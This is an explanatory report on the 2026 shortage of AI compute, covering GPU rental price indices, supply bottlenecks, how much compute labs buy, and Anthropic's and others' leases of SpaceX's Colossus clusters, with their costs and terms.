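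OpenAI had more compute but also had to choose between products. It announced it would close Sora, its video-generation service, partly to free compute for coding and business products built on a new model. The app and website were to close on April 26 and the API in September. Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for compute that would be available soon, and that the company was shelving projects for lack of it. OpenAI also began charging business customers of Codex per token instead of per message, and changed its $20 plan to favour short sessions over long ones.

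Other companies had similar trouble. Google had restricted free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand in November 2025. The coding tool Windsurf introduced daily and weekly quotas in March, and GitHub announced new limits on its Copilot assistant on April 10, citing rapid growth and intensive use.

### What happened to GPU rents

Renting a GPU became much more expensive over the same months. An hour on one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips cost $2.75 in early February and $4.08 in early April, a rise of 48%, according to an index from the data company Ornn. CoreWeave had raised its prices by more than 20% towards the end of 2025, and it began requiring smaller customers, who could previously sign one-year contracts, to sign for three years. It raised list prices by another 25% in July 2026, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of 42 companies' disclosures.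 Old chips also held their value, and CoreWeave signed a contract that runs into 2029 for a chip that dates from 2020.

These rents come from a young market, and the indices that track it measure different things. Ornn's Compute Price Index uses only completed transactions on the spot market, where customers rent chips for immediate use. The index has separate series for the H100, H200, B200 and other GPUs. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, plans to base futures contracts on it, subject to regulatory approval (ICE (2026)). The futures would settle in cash, so they would protect a buyer against a price rise but would not deliver any chips.

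The alternative is to collect advertised prices. The draft method in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) takes hourly H100 prices from 15 providers, excludes the hyperscalers and gives no provider more than a quarter of the total weight. It temporarily drops any provider whose average price moves by more than 33% from its last accepted reading, in case the new price is an error. Advertised prices are easy to collect, but customers may not have paid them. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised rental price of an H100 was 29% above the price in completed transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

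| Date in 2026 | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Blackwell | $2.75 | Completed spot transactions (Ornn) |
| Early April | Blackwell | $4.08 | Completed spot transactions (Ornn) |
| Mid-October | H100 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions |
| Mid-October | H100 | $3.53 | Median of 36 advertised prices |
| November 28 | H100 | $2.95 | "Implied" price |
| November 28 | H200 | $6.88 | "Implied" price |
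| November 28 | B200 (Blackwell) | $9.52 | "Implied" price |
| November 28 | B300 (Blackwell) | $10.85 | "Implied" price |

The November readings come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name the index behind them. They imply that Blackwell rents more than doubled between April and November, but that may be too simple a reading. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so a rent 2.3 times as high is hard to explain. The H100 figures are more plausible and close to 2023 rents.

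These indices track what customers without a multi-year contract pay for the next available chip. They don't cover the labs' own multi-year contracts, which are private.

### Why supply could not respond within months

*AI infrastructure supply and demand* covers 42 companies, from memory makers to data centre owners, and 30 of them reported a shortage of supply or capacity. Most did so on calls with investors, and companies have an interest in describing what they sell as scarce. Five of the 30, including Nvidia and Microsoft, reported a shortage in their formal filings, where a false statement is riskier.

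An AI data centre needs several things that each take a long time to produce.

| What is needed | Time to add more | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip packaging | 12 to 24 months for new chip-making tools, up from about 6 | Shortfall of about 20%, expected to halve by the end of 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | No new capacity before 2027 | Makers sold out |
| Grid connection | Median of 61 months from request to operation | Power availability now a stated risk at Microsoft |
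| Gas turbines for on-site power | GE Vernova mostly sold out through 2030 | Orders open for 2031 |
| Data centre | One to two years to build or reserve | About 1% of North American space vacant |

Packaging joins a processor to its memory. The two sit side by side on a common base, linked by thousands of tiny connections, because an accelerator would otherwise be idle much of the time for lack of data. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, said in July that its tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. It plans to spend 10–20% of its $60–64 billion capital budget for 2026 on packaging and related work, and the bottleneck should ease in 2027.

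Memory supply will take longer to expand because makers cannot add much without new factories. High-bandwidth memory is made of ordinary memory chips stacked on top of one another, and each gigabyte uses about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of standard memory. Contract prices for memory chips roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, yet the volume sold by Micron, one of the three large makers, grew by only a few per cent. Its chief executive said the company could not tell when supply would catch up.

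Electricity is the slowest input to expand. A developer that cannot wait five years for a grid connection can generate power on site, but utilities want the same turbines, and data centres account for only about a fifth of orders at the turbine maker GE Vernova. The chief executive of the cloud company Vultr told the Wall Street Journal that all the power available through 2026 already had a buyer.

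Suppliers also had good reason to expand slowly, because they would be left with empty factories if the boom ended. Heim pointed out that TSMC loses money on a factory that is less than about 80% full, and that turbine makers had seen a decade of flat demand before AI companies asked them for several times as much.

These waits overlap, so a new site's opening date depends on the longest wait that the developer has not yet started. Most of the capacity that came into use in spring 2026 had been ordered in 2024 or 2025. To get a large amount within weeks, Anthropic had to find chips that another company had already installed, as it did with SpaceX in May. Analysts at Bank of America expect demand to exceed supply until at least 2029.

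### How much compute to buy

A lab that orders compute a year or two ahead faces a version of the newsvendor problem from operations research. A newspaper seller must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses the profit on one sale (Cu) for each paper they are short, and the purchase price minus any scrap value (Co) for each paper left unsold.

Suppose the seller has decided on Q papers and is considering one more. It will sell only if demand is greater than Q. If F(Q) is the probability that demand is Q or less, the extra paper earns Cu with probability 1 − F(Q) and loses Co with probability F(Q). Buying more is worthwhile until these balance:

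(1 − F(Q)) × Cu = F(Q) × Co, so F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

The seller should therefore buy up to the point where the chance of meeting all demand equals Cu / (Cu + Co).

Suppose a gigawatt of compute costs a lab $12 billion a year and brings in $36 billion when fully used. (In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei used the same three-to-one ratio in a simplified model of the industry and put the annual cost of a gigawatt at roughly $10–15 billion.) Each gigawatt the lab is short costs it $24 billion in lost profit, and each idle gigawatt costs it $12 billion. The lab should buy until its chance of meeting all demand reaches 24 / 36, or 67%. The table shows its demand forecast for next year and its expected profit, before research and other costs, if it buys exactly enough for each level of demand.

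| Demand | Probability | Chance that demand is no higher | Expected profit if the lab buys this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 20% | 20% | $24.0 billion |
| 2 GW | 25% | 45% | $40.8 billion |
| 3 GW | 25% | 70% | $48.6 billion |
| 5 GW | 20% | 90% | $46.2 billion |
| 10 GW | 10% | 100% | $4.2 billion |

The best choice is 3 GW, the smallest amount in the table that gives the lab more than a 67% chance of meeting demand. The lab still has a 30% chance of running short. If demand reaches 10 GW, the lab will have to turn away 70% of it and will look badly managed, even though it made the best decision given what it knew. A shortage is therefore weak evidence of poor planning. If the lab could sublet idle capacity for $6 billion a gigawatt, Co would fall to $6 billion, the target would rise to 80%, and the best choice would be 5 GW.

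Amodei reasons the same way, but with a much higher cost for buying too much. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying far more compute if Amodei believes AI will match Nobel Prize winners within a few years. Amodei answered that if revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could prevent bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported the remark on February 14, as Claude's outages were becoming frequent.

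The basic newsvendor model maximises average profit and does not include bankruptcy. That suits a newspaper seller, who can make up for a bad day later, but a lab that goes bankrupt cannot recover. In Amodei's example, the company has committed to spend everything it expects to earn for five years, so a shortfall of a fifth means losing $200 billion a year. The illustrative lab would lose $84 billion if it bought 10 GW and demand was only 1 GW. If it could not raise that much money, it should buy less than the amount that maximises average profit. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth, but not for another year of tenfold growth.

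ICE's planned futures on GPU rents might offer a partial hedge. A lab with too much compute could use them to bet on falling rents and would gain if the whole rental market weakened. It would gain nothing if its customers had gone to a competitor, and the futures market would have to become very large to cover a frontier lab's commitments.

Patel reasonably objected that a lab that buys less than its competitors may fall behind for more than a year. That raises Cu, because the lab loses future customers as well as this year's sales. Amodei accepted that buying more would bring some gain but doubted that $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. He was also less sure about when revenue would arrive than about the technology, and said that being wrong by a year could ruin the company.

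Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gives more weight to the danger of buying too little compute. In *Krishna Rao* (2026), a May 13 episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best (transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*), he said that a company that buys too much goes out of business, and one that buys too little cannot serve its customers or stay at the frontier: "It's the same thing." Rao said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes, so Anthropic plans for a range of scenarios one to two years ahead and aims towards the top of the range.

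That is easier to justify if surplus compute is useful, and a lab can use chips for research when customers do not need them. Amodei told Patel that when demand is lower than expected, research gets more than its planned share of compute and the company makes a loss. When demand is higher, research gets less and profit rises. According to Rao, Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even if customers get worse service. It also reserves compute for its employees' own use of Claude, although that compute could otherwise support billions of dollars in revenue. These two policies help explain why the shortage of early 2026 reached paying customers so quickly.

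The amount of service a lab can get from the same chips can change. Anthropic added little compute in the first quarter, according to Rao, because deliveries follow a schedule it may have set 12 months earlier. Its revenue still more than tripled. Anthropic must have got more out of each chip, moved chips from other work, or served some customers less well. It probably did all three, though Rao did not say how much each contributed.

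### Why labs limited use instead of raising prices

Most of the labs' suppliers responded to the shortage by raising prices, while the labs mainly restricted use. Rao's interviewer asked him why a company short of compute does not raise its prices until demand matches supply. Rao answered that Anthropic wants as many businesses as possible to use its models and that customers value stable prices. When Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus models with Opus 4.5, usage rose far more than the company expected.

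Customers' sensitivity to price explains why a lab with spare capacity would keep prices low, but not why a lab without any would. If customers are that sensitive, a modest increase should have ended the shortage, and Anthropic would have earned more from the same chips. Competition explains the low prices better. Business customers build a model into their own software and may not return once they have replaced it, so a lab that expects more chips next year has reason to keep its customers now. When Anthropic restricted use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. A large price rise would have given OpenAI another chance to attract Anthropic's customers.

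Limits also have drawbacks. Retool left because of outages, and a higher price might have kept the service running for the customers who needed it most. Axios reported that Amodei has signalled he would rather lose some customers temporarily than buy too much compute.

Flat subscriptions also make usage limits hard to avoid. Heim told Scientific American that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same $20 a month. Raising everyone's subscription would drive away light users, who cause little of the shortage, while a limit affects only the heavy users.

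Peak-hour limits target the shortage even more precisely, because a user who moves a long job from 10am to the evening frees capacity when it is scarce. A higher price at all hours would also have discouraged use at night, when Anthropic had less need to reduce it. Anthropic can use the same chip to answer customers in the morning and develop models later in the day, and a source told Axios that it schedules training around peak hours.

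Prices rose in less visible ways. A subscriber who gets half as much use for $20 pays twice as much per unit. Customers who moved from flat fees to per-token charges now pay for everything they use, and OpenAI's new $100 plan let heavy Codex users buy longer sessions. Heim expects labs to raise prices openly eventually.

### Whether scarcity makes labs more efficient

People at several frontier labs told Albergotti (2026) they were worried about having bought too little compute, only months after commentators had been warning of an AI bubble. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, he argued that the shortage might help the labs. A shortage of capital usually forces companies to concentrate on their best ideas, and he thought a shortage of compute might do the same while investors were still willing to fund almost anything. His main example was the closure of Sora.

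Anthropic offers better evidence of invention than Sora, which shows only that OpenAI set priorities. Rao said each new version of Opus since Opus 4 had processed tokens more efficiently than the last, by varying amounts. The savings also help with training, because reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, consists largely of running the model. Rao believes Anthropic gets more from its compute than any other frontier lab. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the work on efficiency began years before the 2026 shortage. But Anthropic had a strong reason to do that work because it had less compute than OpenAI.

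But finding these savings takes compute. Rao described research as the source of Anthropic's efficiency gains, and researchers need chips for their experiments. A mild shortage may push a lab to waste less, but one severe enough to cut into research could slow the efficiency gains that would relieve it. Greater efficiency may not end a shortage either, because it allows lower prices, which increase demand, as Anthropic found when it cut the price of Opus.

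## May 2026: Anthropic rents xAI's Colossus 1

In May 2026, Anthropic rented chips owned by SpaceX. They were already installed in Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had built to train its Grok models. Earlier that year, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil".

### How xAI built Colossus 1

xAI began with an existing factory building in 2024 and had its first cluster running 122 days later, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre. The benchmark assumes an undeveloped site, though, and xAI already had walls and a roof. Hetzner (2024) reported that the cluster came online over the Labor Day weekend and that Musk wanted to double its capacity within a few months.

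Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave a much shorter time of 19 days, which covers only the last stage, from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. HotHardware's *Anthropic Leases SpaceXAI’s 220,000 NVIDIA GPU Colossus Cluster in Surprise Partnership* repeats the figure as the time it took to build Colossus. Huang said a supercomputer of this kind normally takes three years to plan and another year to get working.

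The first phase had more than 100,000 H100s, or about 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, according to Lockwood. Supermicro and Dell each supplied half of the racks. Each GPU had its own 400-gigabit Ethernet connection, and three layers of switches joined the servers into one network.

xAI had passed 150,000 GPUs by February 2025 and later went beyond 200,000. It installed whatever Nvidia could deliver at the time, so newer H200s and GB200s joined the original H100s. The investment bank Mirae Asset Securities estimated the final mix at 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. Epoch AI's count of 230,000 chips is slightly higher.

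Electricity was a harder problem. The local grid could not supply enough in 2024, so xAI brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines and ran them without air-pollution permits. xAI and local officials said that temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted 35 turbines from the air. They were near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industrial pollution. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue under the Clean Air Act. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July.

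By then xAI was well into building a second site. It bought a Memphis warehouse for Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 119 chillers there by late August, with about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. SemiAnalysis estimated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much. Colossus 2 later expanded across the state line into Southaven, Mississippi. By the time of the lease, SpaceX reported about one gigawatt of computing power across all its Colossus sites.

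### The agreement

Anthropic announced the lease on May 6, 2026, at its developer conference in San Francisco. The company said it would use all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs available "within the month". Epoch AI puts the site's compute at 276,000 H100 equivalents. By that figure, the lease added nearly a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

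The same day, Anthropic doubled paying subscribers' five-hour limits on Claude Code and stopped reducing Pro and Max subscribers' limits at peak times. It also let API customers send many more requests to its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic would "lift" the five-hour caps, but Anthropic doubled the caps and did not remove them.

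The higher limits took effect before Anthropic expected to have all of Colossus 1. Anthropic may have already had part of the site running, or been willing to run its other chips closer to full capacity for a few weeks. It also credited its other recent compute deals for the increase. These were far larger than Colossus 1 but slower to arrive. Amazon agreed to supply up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026, and 5 GW from Google and the chip designer Broadcom would start to arrive in 2027.

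Neither company gave a price on May 6. The terms, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 with 90 days' notice on either side, became public on May 20, when SpaceX published the prospectus for its share sale. (SpaceX's amendment of June 1 put the first three months outside the right to leave.)

The lease had also grown to include capacity at Colossus 2, according to the prospectus, and Bloomberg called it an expanded deal. SpaceX's amendment put the total at about 325,000 GPUs, so roughly 100,000 must be at Colossus 2. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* identified these as GB200s. If so, they provide about 250,000 H100e, almost as much as all of Colossus 1, and the full lease would have raised Anthropic's compute by more than 40% from the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate that SpaceX kept about 1.1 million H100e for its own lab appears to subtract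 only Colossus 1, so the true figure may be closer to 900,000.

### Why SpaceX had capacity to spare

Musk wrote that he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX's prospectus supports this, since it lists Colossus 2 as the training site for Grok 5. But a cluster no longer needed for training can still be used to answer users' requests, which is what Anthropic wanted it for. Musk's explanation does not address why SpaceXAI did not need the chips to run Grok.

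Grok probably had too few heavy users to need all of xAI's compute. About 117 million people used its features in the month to March 31, 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier. Many of them reached Grok through X, Musk's social network, where someone may ask it only an occasional question. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. By April, Anthropic was earning more than that every two weeks. Revenue is a rough guide to how much compute a product uses, but this gap is very wide. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also noted in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* that Grok lagged behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in both revenue and capability.

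SpaceX first described the capacity as surplus, saying in its May prospectus that the lease let it "monetize unused compute capacity" (quoted in Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*, 2026). In a June amendment, it changed "unused compute capacity" to "a portion of the compute capacity" and added that it had enough for its own models. The new wording is easier to defend to investors, who might ask why the company had bought so many chips it did not need. SpaceX's April agreement to supply GPU capacity to Cursor, a maker of coding software, also suggests that it had some to spare.

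On June 12, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) gave a different explanation, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as one cluster. Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other two, and engineers ran into delays when they tried to connect it, which its ageing network made worse. The site also held several generations of chips, while the newer campuses had mostly Blackwells. SpaceX decided that Colossus 1 would be worth more to an outside customer than to its own engineers.

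In *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) concluded from this report that SpaceX had no surplus and could not make the site work for Grok. That goes further than the evidence, because Ludlow also wrote that the site was "not being fully utilized internally", and the technical problems he described affect large training runs far more than they affect a chatbot. If Grok had been as short of capacity as Claude was, SpaceX could have used Colossus 1 to serve it.

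Technical problems also don't easily explain the Colossus 2 part of the lease. In Ludlow's account, SpaceX rented out an awkward old site and kept the newer ones for its own research, but Anthropic also got about 100,000 of the newer chips. SpaceX had a financial motive to lease out both sites. Its AI business lost almost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company was about to sell shares to investors. The technical problems probably explain why SpaceX offered Colossus 1 first, while weak demand for Grok and the need for revenue explain why it leased out capacity at all.

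### How a slow chip holds back training

Slow chips delay synchronised training, a problem engineers call the straggler effect. Tom's Hardware, drawing on Mirae Asset's analysis, said this was the main reason Colossus 1 was bad for training.

The mixture of chips in Colossus 1 should by itself have wasted fairly little of its computing power. A GB200 is rated at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, and an H200 at the same speed as an H100. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the GB200s finish early and wait, so each contributes only as much as an H100. By Mirae's numbers, the whole cluster would then run at 88% of its rated speed. xAI could also have left the 20,000 GB200s out of the run and used them for something else.

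The loss is much greater if a minority of slow chips joins a large number of fast ones, as in the plan Ludlow described. The table assumes 400,000 GB200s at the newer sites, a round number close to what Epoch AI's estimates imply for mid-2026.

| Chips in the training run | Rated speed (H100e) | Speed with equal shares of work (H100e) | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 alone (200,000 Hopper, 20,000 GB200) | 251,000 | 220,000 | 88% |
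| Newer sites alone (400,000 GB200) | 1,012,000 | 1,012,000 | 100% |
| All sites together | 1,263,000 | 620,000 | 49% |

If the work were split equally, adding Colossus 1 would slow the run by almost 40%. Engineers can avoid most of this loss by giving the slower chips less work. Even then, the run would be at most 25% faster than on the newer sites alone. That gain would disappear if sending results between the sites made each step 25% longer.

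The capacity of the links between the sites matters more than the 10 miles separating them, which light crosses through optical fibre in about 80 microseconds. If the model has a trillion parameters and each site must send the other a two-byte correction for every one, each site sends 2 terabytes per step. That would take 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second, but 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second, which could be longer than the rest of the step. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, so a lab can make this work if its network is good enough.

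Faults also do more damage in larger training runs. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 200,000 GPUs would have one about every 15 minutes. Many of these faults force the whole run back to its last saved state.

Inference avoids most of these problems because each group of chips holding a complete copy of the model works independently. A group of H100s handles fewer requests per second than a group of GB200s, so the software that distributes requests sends it fewer. If a server fails, the lab loses one copy of the model and sends its users to another. The ten miles between Colossus 1 and neighbouring sites hardly affect response times. Business Insider reported that Tom Brown, who is in charge of compute at Anthropic, said the Colossus capacity was for inference.

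A mixed cluster still complicates inference, mainly because the chips have different amounts of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, and one with eight H200s has 1,128. Llama 3 405B, at 810 gigabytes, fits on one H200 server but has to be split between two H100 servers. The lab has to set up and test each arrangement separately.

### What 11% utilisation means

Much of the commentary on the lease cited a figure of about 11% for xAI's model FLOP utilisation (MFU) in spring 2026. The figure comes from The Information, whose source had seen it in an internal memo. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a blog summary of the article, puts the usual level at other labs at about 40%.

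Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so for a training run:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × rated operations per second of each chip)

A cluster of 16,000 H100s, each rated at 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, can train a 405-billion-parameter model on about 2.6 million tokens per second at 40% MFU. At that rate, training on 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, takes about 70 days. At 11% MFU, it takes about 250 days.

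Tom's Hardware applied the 11% figure to Colossus 1 and wrote that 89% of the cluster's theoretical power was going to waste. But The Information's figure covered xAI's whole fleet of around 500,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as Colossus 1 held, so utilisation at Colossus 1 could have been higher or lower. The 89% is also misleading because no lab comes close to 100%. A lab that could reach 40% but gets 11% is losing a little under three-quarters of the work it could do. The mixture of chips cannot account for much of that loss, because on the figures above it would lower utilisation only from 40% to about 35%.

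Low MFU also does not mean that chips are idle. A lab that runs training jobs at 33% MFU for a third of the time and leaves its chips unused for the rest averages 11%, and so does a lab that runs jobs around the clock at 11%. Only the first could rent out chips without cutting back its own jobs. The second lab's chips are in use all day, but because of badly written software or a poor network, they spend most of that time waiting for data or for each other.

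xAI seems to have had both problems. The summary blames intermittent training as well as network delays. It also mentions that some teams reportedly repeated tests they had already finished so that their usage figures would look better. That is better evidence of spare capacity than the 11%, because a team with useful work waiting would have little reason to repeat old tests.

Inference can also have a low MFU when the chips are fully booked. To produce the next token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion one-byte parameters per second. Each parameter is used in two operations per request, so a chip handling 32 requests at once does about 214 trillion operations per second, or 11% of its rated 8-bit speed. Anthropic could therefore use all of Colossus 1 to serve paying customers and still report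 an MFU as low as xAI's.

### What Anthropic received and what SpaceX kept

SpaceX still owns the Colossus buildings and chips and bears their depreciation. Anthropic received the right to use them, along with the supporting CPUs, storage and network. According to the June amendment, Anthropic keeps its rights in its content, models and data.

*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a post in which Musk claimed a right to reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". This would be in addition to the right to end the lease on notice.

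SpaceX's customers also depend on it day to day. In September 2026 SpaceXAI apologised for an outage that affected both Grok and its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Several AI companies had problems around the same time. A tenant can repair its own software, but it has to wait for the owner if the power, cooling or network fails. Anthropic's other cloud providers can also have outages, so running Claude across several providers limits the damage from any one outage.

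### Preparing a cluster for a new tenant

Before a lab can serve customers from another company's cluster, the owner has to stop its own jobs and move its data elsewhere. The owner then erases the storage, resets the machines and removes its staff's access to anything the lab will control.

The tenant needs stronger protection if the owner is a competitor. A model's parameters are among a lab's most valuable secrets, and anyone who copied them could run the model without paying for its development. The tenant can encrypt the parameters in storage and on the network with keys that only it holds, and it can use a network separate from the owner's. But the chips can only calculate with decrypted parameters, and the owner's technicians can physically reach the machines. Nvidia's H100 and later chips have a "confidential computing" mode that stops the host server from reading the GPU's memory.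 This mode reduces the risk but slows computation somewhat, and the tenant still has to trust the chip maker and watch for tampering.

Next, the tenant installs its own software. Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs, so it could avoid rewriting its software for a new family of chips. It still needed more than one version of the software, because GB200s use Arm-based processors made by Nvidia, while H100 servers normally use Intel or AMD processors. The tenant then has to copy the full model to every group of chips that will serve it.

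Engineers first test the hardware by running the chips at full load for hours or days to find the faulty ones, which are bound to turn up among 220,000. They then send the same questions to the new cluster and an existing one and compare the answers. Anthropic learned in 2025 how easily a difference between platforms could make Claude worse without causing an obvious failure. If the answers match, the lab can send the new cluster a small share of its users' requests and increase the share as long as speed and quality hold up.

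The work can proceed one block of servers at a time, so the first blocks can serve customers while engineers are still testing the last. SpaceX's reduced fee for May and June suggests that Anthropic took over the capacity in stages.

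## June to December 2026: more cluster leases and the terms for leaving them

SpaceX wrote in its June 1 prospectus that it expected to sign more contracts like Anthropic's. Four days later it announced one with Google, and the start-up Reflection AI signed another that month. Anthropic kept enlarging its lease, which could now cost up to $120.5 billion. All of these contracts run into 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

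### Google, Reflection AI and Cursor

Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting equipment. It owed a reduced fee before October, while SpaceX brought the chips into use. The full term would cost about $30.4 billion, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

Google's lease was surprising because 110,000 Blackwell chips would add less than 6% to the compute it owned at the end of 2025. The Next Web reported that Google described the lease as temporary capacity to meet a surge in demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. Google normally runs Gemini on its own TPUs, so it would have to either adapt Gemini to Nvidia chips or free some TPUs by moving other work to SpaceX's cluster.

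The contract gave SpaceX until September 30 to provide all the chips, plus a month to make up any shortfall. After that, Google could end the contract immediately or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionately less, according to SpaceX's filing, as quoted by PYMNTS. If SpaceX had provided only 88,000 chips, for example, the fee would have dropped by a fifth, to $736 million. Anthropic needed such a deadline less in May because its first chips were already installed.

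Google seems to have kept its lease after the deadline. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026) still described the June contract as current on November 28. That does not prove that all 110,000 chips arrived on time, since Google could have accepted fewer. The chips' location is also unclear. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a directory page updated on November 27, lists Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection and SpaceXAI as the site's users, but not Google.

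*Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that either side can give notice from January 2027. Google therefore has to pay the full fee for about six months, from October to March, for a total of $5.5 billion, or 18% of the full-term cost.

Reflection AI is about two years old and develops open models. According to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026), it agreed to pay $150 million a month for Nvidia GB300 chips at Colossus 2 from July 2026 through 2029, about $6.3 billion in all. At the rate Google pays per chip, $150 million a month would rent about 18,000 GPUs. Either side could give notice after three months, so Reflection was committed to about six months' rent, or $900 million. Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection, enough to cover most of that.

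Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) cited the deal as a sign that AI companies are increasingly one another's investors, suppliers and customers. Leasing a cluster to a start-up that pays rent out of investors' money is risky, because the start-up can keep paying only while investors are willing to put in more.

Cursor's arrangement is closer to a partnership. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Cursor access to a GPU cluster, and the companies agreed to improve models together, including Grok. SpaceX wanted Cursor's records of how programmers work with AI, such as the prompts they write and the changes they make afterwards. It also got an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the company would owe Cursor $10 billion if it gave up the option, mostly as a "deferred services fee" under the compute agreement, even though SpaceX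 was supplying the chips. The companies have since signed a merger agreement.

Few other labs could lease out compute on this scale. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their own, Google was looking for more, and Meta needs many of its chips for its advertising systems.

### How Anthropic's lease changed

The public terms of Anthropic's lease changed several times in five months, partly because the companies amended the lease and partly because each document described a different part of it.

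| Date in 2026 | Source | Amount | Terms for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | SpaceX's first prospectus | $1.25 billion a month | 90 days' notice |
| May 28 | Musk's post on X | None given | "180-day lease" with 90 days' notice |
| June 1 | SpaceX's amended prospectus | $1.25 billion a month | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| September 30 | Report on Anthropic's draft prospectus | Up to $84.5 billion in total | 90 days' notice |
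| October 26 | Anthropic's S-1 | Up to $120.5 billion in total, about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Musk's 180 days and the prospectus's three years are compatible. Under the June terms, neither company could give notice for three months, and the notice period was another 90 days. The lease therefore had to last about 180 days and could last until May 2029. Anthropic was committed to paying at most $7.5 billion, and either company could have left by early November. The passage Willison quoted from the May prospectus had implied a minimum of only about 90 days.

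*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of the two companies' filings, also quotes Musk as writing that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". That is plausible, because SpaceX was about to train larger versions of Grok and said in its prospectus that it could take capacity back for its own projects. Anthropic was short of compute and had more reason to want a long guarantee.

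The notice clause also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. US securities rules require a company to publish a contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. On May 29, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on them, because either side could end them and SpaceX could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models.

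That argument is now weaker. One customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.03 billion, and Bloomberg reported on October 29 that the customer was Anthropic. SpaceX could still be right that it would find another tenant quickly, but replacing a third of its revenue would be a much larger task than it faced in June.

Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX ended the arrangement when it could have. They signed and amended several agreements between May and October, and the maximum value rose quickly. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reported that Reuters had seen a figure of $84.5 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus. Less than a month later, the figure in Anthropic's public S-1 was $120.5 billion. The monthly fee at full delivery is now about two and a half times the June fee.

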